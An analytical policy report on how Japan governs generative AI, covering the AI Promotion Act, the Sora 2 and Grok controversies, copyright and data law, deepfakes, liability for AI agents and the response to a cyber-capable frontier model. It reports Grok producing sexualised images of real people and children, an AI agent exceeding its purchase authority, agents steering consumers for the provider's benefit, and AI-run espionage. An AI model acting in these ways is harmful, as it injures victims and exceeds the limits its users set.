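
The headquarters declined to set an absolute standard for any of this. Each company decides what is appropriate in light of its size, its role and the risks of its AI. If someone asks about training data that is a trade secret, for example, the company should first consider the request sincerely and discuss it.

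The guideline has no section on frontier models, no capability threshold and no mention of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The points on cyberattacks and unintended behaviour come closest to extreme risk, but they apply equally to a small chatbot company and to OpenAI. A footnote recommends combining internal tests with independent external ones. Another lists the Hiroshima code of conduct, which advises testing for weapons risks, among the international norms that companies should draw on.

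In one place, the headquarters asks more of companies whose AI has a large influence on society. They should try to find ways to share profits with the owners of creative work and other data. In late 2025 the government was evidently more concerned with artists than with biological risks when it considered the obligations of large developers to Japan.

The headquarters promised to review the guideline continually but set no dates, and said the ministries should align their own guidelines with it. Officials also publicized it. In March 2026, for instance, the health ministry sent it to the Japan Hospital Association to pass on to members. By November 2026, a separate working group was revising the government's classification of AI risks. A new classification would probably affect the guideline, but outsiders have had little chance to follow the work because, 日本時事新聞 reports, the secretariat's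 papers for all three meetings were confidential.

### Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos with sound from written instructions. Users soon posted many clips on social media that closely resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach* and *Spirited Away*. The app was opt-out, so the owner of a character had to ask OpenAI to exclude it. Akihisa Shiozaki, the LDP's deputy secretary-general, tried the app and complained that it refused to generate characters owned by American companies such as Disney.

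The Cabinet Office sent OpenAI a request on Monday 6 October, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for both AI and intellectual property strategy, announced it that Friday. He said the request was to avoid anything that could infringe copyright, and called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures". The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, made more specific demands on television that Sunday. The Japan Times (2025) reports that Japan wanted OpenAI to get permission before using a character (an opt-in system) and to delete content when a copyright holder asked. Taira also thought owners should be paid.

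This request looks informal, since it came through the Cabinet Office's intellectual property staff and the press accounts do not tie it to Article 16. Hypebeast's *Irreplaceable Treasures* (2025) reports that officials hinted at using the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not comply, but the clearest threat came from Shiozaki, a party politician. Neowin's *"Stop ripping off manga and anime," Japan's government warns OpenAI* reports that he wanted the government to use Article 16, if matters did not improve, to ask OpenAI for Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and its record of deleting material on request.

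OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the copyright complaints, and the company was exploring ways to share revenue. Digital Policy Alert's *Japan*, a summary of Kiuchi's statement, lists three changes OpenAI planned: an opt-out system for rights holders, more openness about training data and stronger filters.

An opt-out system was less than Taira had asked for. Under it, a manga artist's characters are available by default, even if she has never heard of Sora 2. It is unclear whether OpenAI later accepted Japan's opt-in demand in full, or whether the government later used Article 16.

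The episode is modest evidence that a public request can work on a company like OpenAI, which has a Japanese subsidiary and wants Japanese customers. But seventeen Japanese publishers also condemned the app and warned of legal action, CoinGeek reported, and a lawsuit, unlike a Cabinet Office request, can cost a company money.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking it to alter photographs to show real people in bikinis or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 of children. The group based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*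 (2026). The estimate is not specific to Japan, where tens of millions of people reportedly use X.

The Japanese government had just published advice on this problem. The headquarters had asked developers to suppress sexually altered images ten days before the period covered by the estimate began.

By 16 January, the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements but had not received a reply, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Officials had also sent X written questions about how it prevented violations of people's privacy and control over their likeness. Onoda, who had succeeded Kiuchi as AI minister, said publicly that day that the government would quickly consider every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve.

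Bernama (2026), carrying a report by Kyodo News, says that the government had asked X to report on its plans and might issue guidance under the AI law if it saw no improvement. The request itself was therefore apparently not guidance under Article 16. Officials may, however, have regarded the written questions as an Article 16 inquiry, since they can collect information under the article without any special procedure.

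X's main changes came before Onoda spoke. On 9 January it said it had limited image editing to paying users, though The Star reported that others could still edit images. On 14 January xAI announced it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Cabinet Office may have sent its request before then, but the press reports do not give its date.

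Other governments had been putting heavier pressure on X, so it is hard to credit Japan with much of the result. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines restricted access to Grok, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January under a law that allows it to fine X or restrict its service, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026).

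The result was also incomplete. In the first sample taken by the research group AI Forensics, about half of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing. The group's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share had dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January, but that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures. Months later, the magazine WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women made with Grok's image generator. xAI removed the ones identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

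It is unclear whether X answered the Japanese government's questions. If it did not, the government's next step under the Act was to issue guidance, which X could also have ignored. After that, officials could have publicly criticised the company again, but the Act did not let them fine it, order it to change Grok or block the service. Police could pursue individual users under criminal law, and the government could propose a new law, but neither would have stopped Grok from producing more images that month.

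### The companies that did not cooperate

On 9 April 2026 the expert panel discussed what to do about the Act. Two members, Ikegai and Okada, had helped draft the 2024 proposal for a law with penalties. According to the minutes, Ikegai said that Article 16 relied on voluntary answers and that the problem was how to make guidance effective as AI became part of society's infrastructure. He thought the Act needed continual improvement. Okada also wanted to keep the Act under review, but he urged the government to make the most of the existing law by using its power of inquiry quickly against serious infringements.

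Okada's approach was worth trying because the government had rarely used the power in public. The approach could show which companies answered. Officials also planned to have J-AISI give technical support to Article 16 inquiries into subjects such as deepfakes, copyright infringement and discrimination in hiring. Better technical questions make it harder for a company to answer vaguely, but they do not help if the company does not reply at all.

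Some companies apparently did not cooperate with Article 16 inquiries. In its November 2026 outline, the amendment working group listed this among the limits of the current system when it argued for binding rules, but it did not name the companies or identify the inquiries.

The outline does not mention X, and although X is an obvious guess because it had not replied by 16 January, a late reply is different from a refusal. The companies could just as well be makers of obscure deepfake apps or developers that declined to discuss their safety measures. Which kind they are matters for the design of a new law, because a penalty for refusing to answer would have little effect on an anonymous app maker abroad.

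If the businesses refused outright, they probably breached their duty to cooperate under Article 7. They got no bad publicity, because the working group left their names out of the outline. The government may have had good reasons not to name them, such as protecting trade secrets or hoping for a later answer. But the Act has no penalties, so naming a company is one of the few ways to put pressure on it.

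### When publicity is not enough

Sora 2 and Grok were favourable cases for a law that relies on publicity. Anyone could see the videos and pictures, the victims or copyright owners were easy to identify, and people in many countries were angry at the same time. OpenAI and xAI could reduce the problem by adding filters rather than withdrawing their models. Japan benefited from changes that xAI made for users everywhere, partly under pressure from governments with stronger powers.

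Japan would have less help with a problem that mainly affected Japanese people, such as a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice only in Japanese. It would have to rely on its own market, which gives it little influence over a company whose users will stay even if the government disapproves.

Publicity is least useful against extreme risks, because ministers can complain about viral clips but not about a dangerous test result that a developer keeps private.

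## Copyright, personal data and liability: how other laws govern generative AI

Other Japanese laws have more force than the AI Promotion Act. Copyright owners can sue, the data protection regulator can issue binding orders, and the police can arrest people who distribute fake pornography. Most of these laws are older than ChatGPT. Since 2023 the government has mainly explained how they apply to generative AI and added a voluntary code on training data. The Diet amended the data protection law in July 2026, but the change has not yet taken effect.

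Each law protects particular people from a particular harm. Suppose a company trains a model on licensed chemistry papers that contain no personal data. If the model gives an amateur real help in making a nerve agent, neither copyright law nor data protection law stops the company from releasing it or gives officials a reason to test it.

### Article 30-4 and AI training

Training a model involves copying huge numbers of texts and pictures, which normally requires the copyright owners' permission. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the Diet adopted in 2018, waives this requirement for anyone who copies a work without aiming to enjoy the thoughts or feelings in it, as a reader enjoys a novel, or to let others enjoy them. The article gives data analysis as an example of copying without this aim. A company can therefore generally copy a million novels to work out statistical patterns in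 Japanese, and sell the resulting model, without asking or paying the novelists.

The company does need permission if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the way the company uses it. The usual official example is a database sold for data analysis, because a developer that copied it for free would take away the owner's market. Many illustrators fear losing commissions to AI pictures in their style, but the advisory subcommittee that interpreted the law in March 2024 did not regard such competition as unreasonable harm in itself.

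The subcommittee also explained that training falls outside Article 30-4 if the developer wants the model to reproduce creative expression from the training works, for example by training an existing model further on one manga so that it draws the manga's characters. Copyright does not protect a style as such, so Inoue and Kamata describe this limit too broadly when they write that the exemption also stops applying when a developer trains a model to imitate a particular style. A model that draws in the general manner of 1980s manga carries much less legal risk than one that redraws a particular character.

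A picture made with AI infringes copyright only if it is substantially similar to an existing work and depends on it. Someone who draws a similar picture without knowing the original does not infringe. But if a developer trained its model on the original, the official interpretation presumes dependence, and Inoue and Kamata say the developer must then prove otherwise. The person who generated the picture is primarily liable, but the developer or service provider may be too. A court could order them to stop, to remove works from a dataset or, in extreme cases, to destroy the model.

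Copyright owners can ask a court to order a model destroyed, which is a harsher measure than anything in the AI Promotion Act. They can do so only to stop infringement, so a court could order destruction because a model infringes copyright in cartoon characters, but not because it helps people with weapons.

In July 2025, Inoue and Kamata relied on the subcommittee's interpretation, which does not bind courts, and cited no Japanese judgment on AI training. In August, three newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, in Tokyo. They complain mainly about a service that retrieves and summarises current articles, so a court could decide the cases without ruling on how far Article 30-4 covers training.

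### The principle code on training data

An artist who wants to sue over an AI-generated image can show that it resembles her work by comparing the two, but often only the developer knows whether her work was used for training. The government's voluntary principle code on generative AI and intellectual property gives her a way to ask.

A Cabinet Office panel started discussing AI and intellectual property in October 2023. Officials published a draft code in December 2025, after the dispute over Sora 2, and the Cabinet Office received 2,161 comments on it. Some commenters wanted binding rules, while others wanted the government to start work on a law if a certain number of companies ignored the code.

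The panel broadly approved a revised version on 18 August 2026. The government adopted it a week later, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*, and began accepting companies' filings on 26 October. The code has no legal force, although the title of Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* could suggest that it does.

The code covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in Japan, wherever they are based. It leaves out researchers who release nothing to the public, and systems that a company builds from one client's data for that client's own use. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* contains three principles:

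| Principle | What the company should do | Who can ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish an outline of its models, training data, web crawlers and protection of intellectual property | Nobody needs to ask |
| 2 | Say whether particular web addresses were in its training data | Rights holders who have started or are preparing legal proceedings, and their lawyers |
| 3 | Say the same about pages with content like something its AI produced | The user who generated the content |

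Under the first principle, a company describes the types of data it used but does not list every work. It should say whether it used synthetic data and name its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. It should also disclose how it deals with paywalls, pirate sites and machine-readable instructions not to crawl a site, and how it keeps long-term records such as training logs.

The second principle could help the artist. She would send the developer the address of the page with her work, explain why she suspects copying, and promise to use the answer only for her stated purpose. A user who asks under the third principle must supply the prompt and the result, and cannot use the answer in a lawsuit. A business might make such a request before printing an AI-made poster, for example, if it found a very similar picture online.

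#### What counts as an explanation

A company that accepts the code publishes how it follows each principle, or why it does not, and notifies the Cabinet Office. Officials then add the company to a public list. According to the filing form, they check that the company is in business and that its web page exists, but not whether its disclosures match the code.

The final version of the code partly answers the Japan Association of New Economy's complaint that the standard for explanations was unclear:

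- A company that has not yet set up a way to answer requests should say when it expects to be ready.
- A company whose terms of service limit its answers should explain why it has those terms.
- A company may refuse if it gives grounds for saying that an answer is technically impossible.
- A company does not have to reveal trade secrets or sensitive information about safety and security.

Officials' sample disclosures include the example of a company that cannot name its model's supplier because it has signed a confidentiality agreement. When a panel member from the start-up sector asked about small firms that cannot afford the work of disclosure, officials replied that cost alone would be hard to accept as a reason for not disclosing, according to the minutes (内閣府, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）*, 2026).

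Most of the changes after the consultation favoured AI companies. Officials narrowed the definition of who the code covers, stated that the code is not binding, and removed a reference to the EU's AI Act. They also added a request that people not criticise a company immediately just because it withholds some information. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, welcomed the revision. But officials also dropped an exception for open-source software that both businesses and rights holders had questioned.

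#### The first filings

Five companies filed on the first day: Google, ABEJA, SB Intuitions, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. OpenAI was not on the list as of 27 October. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Google followed the first principle but rejected the other two. Google said that a model does not store its training data or the data's web addresses, that it could not reliably tell outsiders whether it had used a particular address, and that answers could expose trade secrets or safety information.

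Google's first reason is weak because the artist wants to know what went into the training data, and a developer can keep a record of that even if the model contains none. The second reason is stronger because the code covers only information that a company can easily check, but Google did not say whether or when it would build such a system.

ABEJA also refused individual requests, saying it did not have the addresses its training data came from. SB Intuitions, which develops the Sarashina models, agreed to answer both rights holders and users as far as it considers reasonable, depending on what records it has.

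The main weakness of the second principle is that a developer that admits an artist's work was in its training data helps the artist in court, because the admission supports the presumption of dependence. A developer that refuses to answer loses little, because nobody at the Cabinet Office judges its reasons. On 18 August, panel member Atsushi Okada questioned how far companies would voluntarily answer someone they were in a dispute with. Officials acknowledged that they might have to consider legislation if experience showed a need.

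The artist can still sue without an answer, then put written questions to the developer and ask the court to order it to produce documents. These procedures have more force than the code, but she has to pay for a lawsuit before she knows whether she has a good case.

### Personal data

In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator, warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal information, such as medical histories, without consent. It also asked the company to explain in Japanese how it would use people's data. The commission cautioned users of AI as well. For example, a clinic that enters patients' details into a chatbot may break the law if the provider keeps them for training. Inoue and Kamata found no further public warnings or enforcement against AI developers by July 2025.

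Businesses had complained that they had to ask each person for permission to use sensitive data. In January 2026, The Japan News reported that the government planned to relax consent rules for statistics and add a financial penalty for misusing data. The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April, the Diet passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July, according to Mondaq. It applies to foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan to offer them goods or services.

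#### Easier use for AI training

Japanese companies generally do not need consent to use ordinary personal information if they tell people what they will use it for. They do need consent to collect sensitive information, to pass personal data to another organisation, and to use data for a new purpose. The amendment creates an exception for "statistical creation", which includes training AI on large datasets.

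Under this exception, a hospital group could give patient records to the developer of a diagnostic model without asking every patient. The parties would have to publish information about the arrangement, and the developer could not use the records for other purposes or pass them on. The exception covers only low-risk uses that the commission specifies in its rules.

A table of average blood pressures reveals nothing about any one patient, but language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. If the commission's rules treat all AI training as equivalent to statistics, patients could lose control of their records without the protection that averages provide.

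#### The surcharge

Previously, the commission could not impose a financial penalty itself. The amendment lets it order a surcharge when a violation meets five conditions. Suppose a dating app sells the private messages of 40,000 users to a chatbot developer for ¥30 million. It does not ask for consent or publish anything about the sale, so it cannot rely on the exception for statistics.

1. **The violation is of a listed type.** The app passed personal data to another company without consent, which is on the list.
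2. **The company received money or something else of value for it.** The app received ¥30 million.
3. **The company failed to take reasonable care.** Nobody at the app checked whether the sale was legal. The commission has yet to explain what reasonable care requires, but a company with no compliance system would probably fail this test.
4. **The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.** The messages reveal users' sexual orientation and health, so the commission could probably establish this.
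5. **More than 1,000 people are affected.** The sale involved 40,000.

The surcharge would correspond to what the app received, about ¥30 million, although the cabinet still has to decide how to calculate it. If the app had sold the messages of only 900 people, it would have paid no surcharge, however intimate the messages were.

A surcharge equal to the gain is a weak deterrent if companies have a good chance of not being caught. If the commission discovered one such sale in four, the average surcharge per sale would be ¥7.5 million, compared with a gain of ¥30 million. Companies also risk bad publicity and, in some cases, criminal penalties, which the amendment increases.

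Because of the second condition, the surcharge also fits data sellers better than AI developers. The chatbot developer in the example paid for the messages, and a developer that copies personal data from public websites usually receives nothing for the copying itself. The commission might argue that subscription fees for the finished model count, but those fees are much less directly linked to the violation.

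The amendment contains other protections that affect AI companies. For instance, when the law requires consent and the person is under 16, a company must in principle get it from a parent or guardian. Companies that collect certain biometric data, such as facial features that a camera can record without people noticing, must tell people in advance.

None of these changes is in force yet. The stronger criminal penalties start on 17 January 2027. The main reforms, including the surcharge and the exception for AI training, will start on a date the cabinet chooses, no later than 17 July 2028.

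### Deepfakes

Japan deals with deepfakes mainly through general laws. Under the Penal Code, posting a sexual deepfake may count as distributing obscene material, which carries up to two years in prison. If the picture damages the victim's reputation, posting it may be defamation, which carries up to three years.

Laws written for real sexual images apply less well to AI-generated ones. The 2014 law against revenge pornography covers the sharing of genuine private images, and an image that puts a real face on an invented body does not clearly qualify. The child pornography law protects real children, so it does not cover a picture of a child who never existed. Prosecutors have a stronger case when the image is an altered photograph of a real child.

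Victims can also sue for damages. Since April 2025, the Information Distribution Platform Act has required the largest platforms to accept removal requests and normally to tell the person their decision within a week, though they may decide to leave the picture up. A victim who wants to sue an anonymous user can ask for the user's identity under the same Act. The principle code also recommends this route when someone spreads infringing material on social media.

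These rules mostly apply to the person who posts a picture and the platform that hosts it. They do not require the developer of an image generator to test it or add filters before release, so the government could only ask X to change Grok.

Officials acknowledged some of the difficulties, such as measuring the harm, in their 2025 study of sexual deepfakes. In the AI Basic Plan of July 2026, the government again listed deepfakes among risks that were becoming more complex and serious, according to 日本時事新聞. Better criminal laws would help victims whose abusers the police can identify, but would not deal with the downloadable software the study found.

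### AI agents and work reserved for people

On 24 November 2026, the Digital Agency's expert panel took up two questions that existing law does not answer clearly. One is how much of the work reserved by law for qualified people, such as lawyers and tax accountants, can be done by AI. The other is who is responsible when an AI agent makes a contract or causes damage. The panel has 12 members, including law professors, lawyers and heads of AI companies.

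#### Licensed professions

The agency's staff divided reserved work into seven kinds: writing documents, making judgments, certifying, advising, representing people, supervising and physical work. Software alone could do or assist with the first five, while supervising and physical work would also need equipment such as cameras or robots.

One proposal is to consider both how the service is designed and who uses it. A tax accountant who uses a chatbot to draft a return would usually have no legal problem. An unlicensed company that sells the public an AI substitute for a tax accountant probably would, even if customers operated the software themselves, because the law may treat the work as the company's own.

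The justice ministry had already tried to draw such a line for lawyers in August 2026, when it issued guidelines on legal AI services for businesses. The guidelines are based on whether a company designs the service for actual or almost unavoidable disputes. Software that reviews ordinary contracts is generally lawful if the provider has no special features for disputes and takes steps to prevent misuse. Software that drafts a lawsuit or a settlement may be illegal. This gives developers a usable test, but it depends heavily on how a company describes its product, and customers can use an ordinary drafting tool in a dispute.

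#### The ¥50,000 earphones

The agency illustrated the question of responsibility with a purchase. A customer tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than ¥20,000 and gives it authority to pay. The agent orders a product for ¥50,000, and the shop accepts the order. One company developed the ordering function and another provides the agent, so the customer, the shop and both companies could dispute who pays.

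If the customer had used a human agent, Article 99 of the Civil Code would bind the customer to any contract the agent made for them within the agent's authority. If the agent exceeded that authority, Article 110 could still bind the customer when the other side had good reason to believe the agent was authorised. A shop that saw a valid account and an authorised payment might make the same argument about an AI agent. But AI cannot hold legal rights or duties, and the Code's rules on agents assume that the agent can.

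The agency starts from the principle that people must always bear final responsibility, but it did not say who should pay for the earphones. It suggested that the developer should design the function properly, the provider should explain the service, and the customer should control the agent's permissions and check purchases. These duties may conflict in practice, since a customer who has to check every purchase gets little benefit from the agent. The agency also wants the panel to consider activity logs, insurance and accident investigations, because victims may be unable to prove how an AI system caused their loss.

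日本時事新聞 reports that the panel planned to meet again on 3 December and settle the basic approach to reserved work by the end of the month. Work on responsibility will continue in 2027 and contribute to a package of reforms around June, alongside the next AI Basic Plan. The panel has not proposed a bill.

A separate panel at the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, is studying how AI affects people's choices. For example, an AI agent might repeatedly steer a customer towards products that benefit its provider without the customer noticing. In an outline of 26 November, the commission's staff argued that protection should not depend on consumers realising they have been harmed. The staff plan chapters on the limits of existing civil law and the role of Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, but have not yet written them.

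The Digital Agency's panel will also consider whether victims could use the Product Liability Act, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the victim cannot prove negligence. The Act covers physical goods, so it could apply to a delivery robot but probably not to a chatbot on a website. Extending it to software could give developers a stronger reason to test their models. But a developer could still release a dangerous model and would pay only after it caused damage, and no AI company could pay for the harm from a pandemic.

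## April to October 2026: cyber-capable models and the turn towards binding rules

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, began a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. By late October the Japanese government had set up a working group to consider amending the AI Promotion Act, which was then less than 18 months old. The South Korean newspaper Asia Today calls Mythos the direct trigger for the change in policy. Mythos probably explains why the change came so quickly, but LDP politicians and some of the government's advisers were already unhappy with Article 16 of the Act, which lets officials question and advise companies. They were concerned about copyright and deepfakes as well as cyberattacks.

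### What Mythos could do, and who could use it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker get in, read data or take control. Asia Today reports that Mythos found previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote working attack code by itself. It could search large amounts of source code without constant human direction. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, many of them serious, in software that the internet depends on, and called on industry to organise a joint defence urgently.

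*金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* (柏村, 2026), a paper from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, cautioned that nobody had shown that Mythos could defeat well-defended systems. Its main concern was that if attackers can find flaws faster, defenders have to fix them faster. 柏村 wanted financial firms to remove outdated technology, install the most important patches first and check their contracts with suppliers.

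Defenders can use the same abilities, but Anthropic decided who could use Mythos. When a foreign software company uses such a model to fix an operating system, Japanese users get the fix too. But a Japanese bank or power company also runs programs written only for itself, and nobody abroad is likely to search those for flaws. Without a comparable model, its engineers would work with weaker tools than some attackers might soon have.

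The government's expert panel discussed this dependence on 26 June. According to the panel's minutes, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony said Japan had to consider the security risk of other countries cutting off its access to AI. Ren Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, wanted Japan to be able to switch between many models so that a supplier or government would gain little by cutting it off. Yosuke Okada, the head of ABEJA, thought it was unrealistic for Japan to do everything itself and wanted the government to decide what it could leave to allies.

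Ito's argument works well for office work, where many models are good enough, but less well for the newest cyber capabilities, which perhaps only one or two foreign companies can supply at a given time.

### The financial regulator's working group

The Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises banks, responded quickly. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks, the head of the stock exchange and an official from the National Cybersecurity Office. The FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) records that she called the danger "a threat that is already upon us" after the meeting.

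According to the agency's Japanese summary, Katayama said finance came first because financial systems are closely connected and process transactions in real time, so a cyberattack on one could immediately disturb markets and make people doubt whether banks were sound. The meeting approved a joint working group with the industry, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos*.

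Okasaka reported for Reuters that the group had 36 members, including large banks, internet-only banks, the Bank of Japan and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive from the Mizuho banking group was to chair it, and Katayama expected the US government to contribute. The group first met on 14 May.

On 20 May the group considered having financial firms deliberately shut down their systems in response to an attack that used Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack*. A shutdown could stop an attack from spreading, but it would also prevent customers from making payments. Jiji described the proposal as a draft that had not yet been adopted.

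Two days later the FSA and the Bank of Japan sent financial firms the group's short-term recommendations. In their letter, they asked top managers to take part directly and said the request reflected the situation at the time. They were more concerned about the number of patches firms might need to install than about any single sophisticated attack. If AI finds hundreds of flaws at once, software companies will issue hundreds of patches, and a bank has to test each one before installing it on a live payment system. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published patch to work out which flaw it fixes. MLex's *Japan's financial sector urged to prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) also treats the possible need for large-scale patching as the main concern.

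Soft law worked well here. The regulator issued practical advice about six weeks after Mythos was released, and the banks had good reason to listen to their own supervisor. But the advice was about how banks should cope with such models. It did not require developers to test their next models, warn Japan about them or delay their release.

The rest of the government took a similar approach. On 18 May it issued an alert to government bodies and critical infrastructure operators, asking for leadership from senior managers, basic security measures and faster repairs. It also published a package of cyber measures called Project YATA-Shield, and by late June it had begun looking for weaknesses in its own important systems.

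### The LDP's case for penalties

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) made the strongest call for a change in the law. In slides summarising its proposals in April, an LDP subcommittee asked for stronger enforcement of Article 16. The full text of 19 May, the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026, provisional English edition), was more explicit, asking the Cabinet Office to consider more effective measures, including penalties, against "malicious" businesses that ignored requests under the article.

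Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, three of the five volunteers who drafted the 2024 proposal for a law with penalties, were in the subcommittee's working group. The white paper calls the 2024 draft the foundation of the AI Promotion Act, although the Act left out the draft's binding parts.

#### Information before an emergency

The LDP argued for penalties mainly because officials need to find out quickly what has happened when the first signs of a problem appear, so that they can tell the public and decide what to do. Article 16 is their main way of getting this information. But the party argued that the EU, the United States and China had wider legal powers to demand information, and that Japan must not know less than they did in an emergency. Some companies had already failed to cooperate with inquiries under the Act.

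The LDP's comparison is strongest for the EU, whose AI Act had moved from legislation to enforcement. The party did not name the American or Chinese powers it had in mind. It was comparing powers to obtain information rather than the size of fines, so its proposal was much narrower than the EU's law. A company would risk a penalty for ignoring officials but would have no new duty to make its AI safe.

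The party also challenged the reasoning behind the 2025 Act. Japanese governments normally want concrete evidence of a need before they propose a law, and the study group behind the Act had wanted to observe companies first. The LDP now said that AI was changing so fast that it no longer made sense to wait for serious accidents or harm before starting work on legislation. It wanted the government to constantly review the statute as well as the guidelines. Starting earlier is a better approach to extreme risks, although it gives legislators less evidence for judging whether a new rule is proportionate.

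The LDP's proposal has two weaknesses. It does not explain what makes a business malicious, and a developer may have a good reason to refuse to answer. For instance, a company that has found flaws in a widely used program may want to tell as few people as possible until the program's maker has fixed them. A penalty for refusing would need an exception for such cases, or officials would need a secure way to receive the answer.

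A right to information would also have given Japan only part of what it wanted from Anthropic in April. Officials could have asked how Mythos performed in tests, but even a satisfactory answer would not have let Japanese engineers use the model.

The LDP came closer to proposing a safety duty in a second, more tentative recommendation. It asked the Cabinet Office to keep considering whether companies that develop or provide AI important to society's infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. This was a reduced version of the regular reports in the 2024 draft, with no deadline and no list of companies.

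#### Copyright, deepfakes and security in one document

The subcommittee had been hearing about very different problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to it in October 2025. TikTok's Japanese unit reported on Seedance 2.0, a video generator, in February, and groups worried about AI-made voices appeared before it in April. The subcommittee began drafting its conclusions on 23 April, only 16 days after the release of Mythos.

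The LDP's chapter on trust covers deepfakes and copyright infringement, then AI agents whose mistakes could endanger lives and national security. It describes Mythos alongside a November 2025 case in which Anthropic said it had stopped a large espionage campaign where AI carried out most of the attack by itself.

The LDP wanted officials to use Article 16 for copyright too. It said that if a service often produced infringing material, the Cabinet Office should ask the provider about its training data and its measures to prevent close copies, and follow up with guidance. The party thought requests from the government and the LDP had brought some improvement from foreign companies, but noted that Japanese copyright owners had rarely gone to court. It also wanted the government to explain when imitating a performer's voice infringes the performer's rights, and to keep discussing whether this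 needed a statute.

Using one power for all of this makes some sense, since officials need answers from the developer whether they are investigating a video generator or a cyber-capable model. Copyright infringement and deepfakes also had many identifiable victims, which probably made penalties easier to defend politically. But a manga publisher can wait a month for an answer about training data, while a power grid operator may need to hear about a new attack within hours.

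To counter cyberattacks, the LDP recommended work that could begin without a new law. It said the National Cybersecurity Office should collect the safety reports that developers publish with their models, and government bodies and infrastructure operators should check their systems and plan for AI-driven attacks. The party wanted J-AISI to offer experts high and flexible pay. It also asked the communications ministry to lead international talks on when to audit especially powerful models and how to contain one that threatened society. This last request covers more than cyberattacks, and the party left the content of the audits to be decided in the talks.

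### The revised AI Basic Plan

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. A draft revision followed on 19 June 2026, and Jiji Press reported that the draft's warning about cyberattacks was written with models such as Mythos in mind. On 10 July Prime Minister Takaichi said that advanced AI would help solve social problems and strengthen the country but also brought new risks of misuse. The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July.

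*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026, English version) is still mostly about getting more people and companies to use AI, but it pays more attention to frontier models than before. The cabinet promised to "proactively and continuously review" the AI Act and related rules because such models made risks more complex and serious. It also promised to use Article 16 more quickly. The translators use "highly capable frontier AI" for a Japanese term that literally means "high-performance AI", the name of the category in the later draft amendment.

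#### What J-AISI would do

The plan gives J-AISI a clearer role in national security. The institute is to collect information on the cyber abilities of AI models and run its own evaluations of those abilities. It is also to assess frontier models to help prevent events that threaten the country, and to help share information in a crisis. The cabinet wanted a way to pass the institute's findings to the ministries so that they could change their rules and practices.

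That last measure is useful because test results do little good unless someone acts on them. But the plan does not give J-AISI a right to access any model. For cyber defence, the cabinet promised "further cooperation" with foreign government agencies and AI developers, without a specific commitment from anyone to provide early access.

Suppose a developer gives a new model to its American partners in September and releases it to everyone in October. Access in September would let J-AISI tell ministries what the model can do and give infrastructure operators a month to search for flaws. Otherwise, J-AISI would get the model at the same time as attackers. A foreign agency with early access could share its findings, but it may be unable to pass on the model itself, and its tests may not cover software used only in Japan.

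J-AISI also needed people to do the work, but Cabinet Office slides from July only repeated the earlier aim of doubling its staff.

#### Checking critical systems with foreign models

The cabinet decided to use frontier models to look for weaknesses in critical systems across the government. It would also warn infrastructure operators and software suppliers, and extend the work begun in finance to other fields.

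The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟) pointed out in its comments on the draft that a model may need to read a program's source code to check it thoroughly, and that this code would be very useful to an attacker. It suggested running the checks in protected computing environments where even the system's administrators could not see the code or the model. The National Cybersecurity Office told the expert panel that it was using several models and taking account of how each would handle information.

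The cabinet's longer-term answer to dependence was "AI sovereignty". The government wanted to avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company, and to be able to keep working if a supplier cut it off, especially in defence, administration and critical infrastructure. Japan would not try to make everything itself, but would concentrate on AI for particular industries and for robots, where its companies have data and experience that foreign developers lack.

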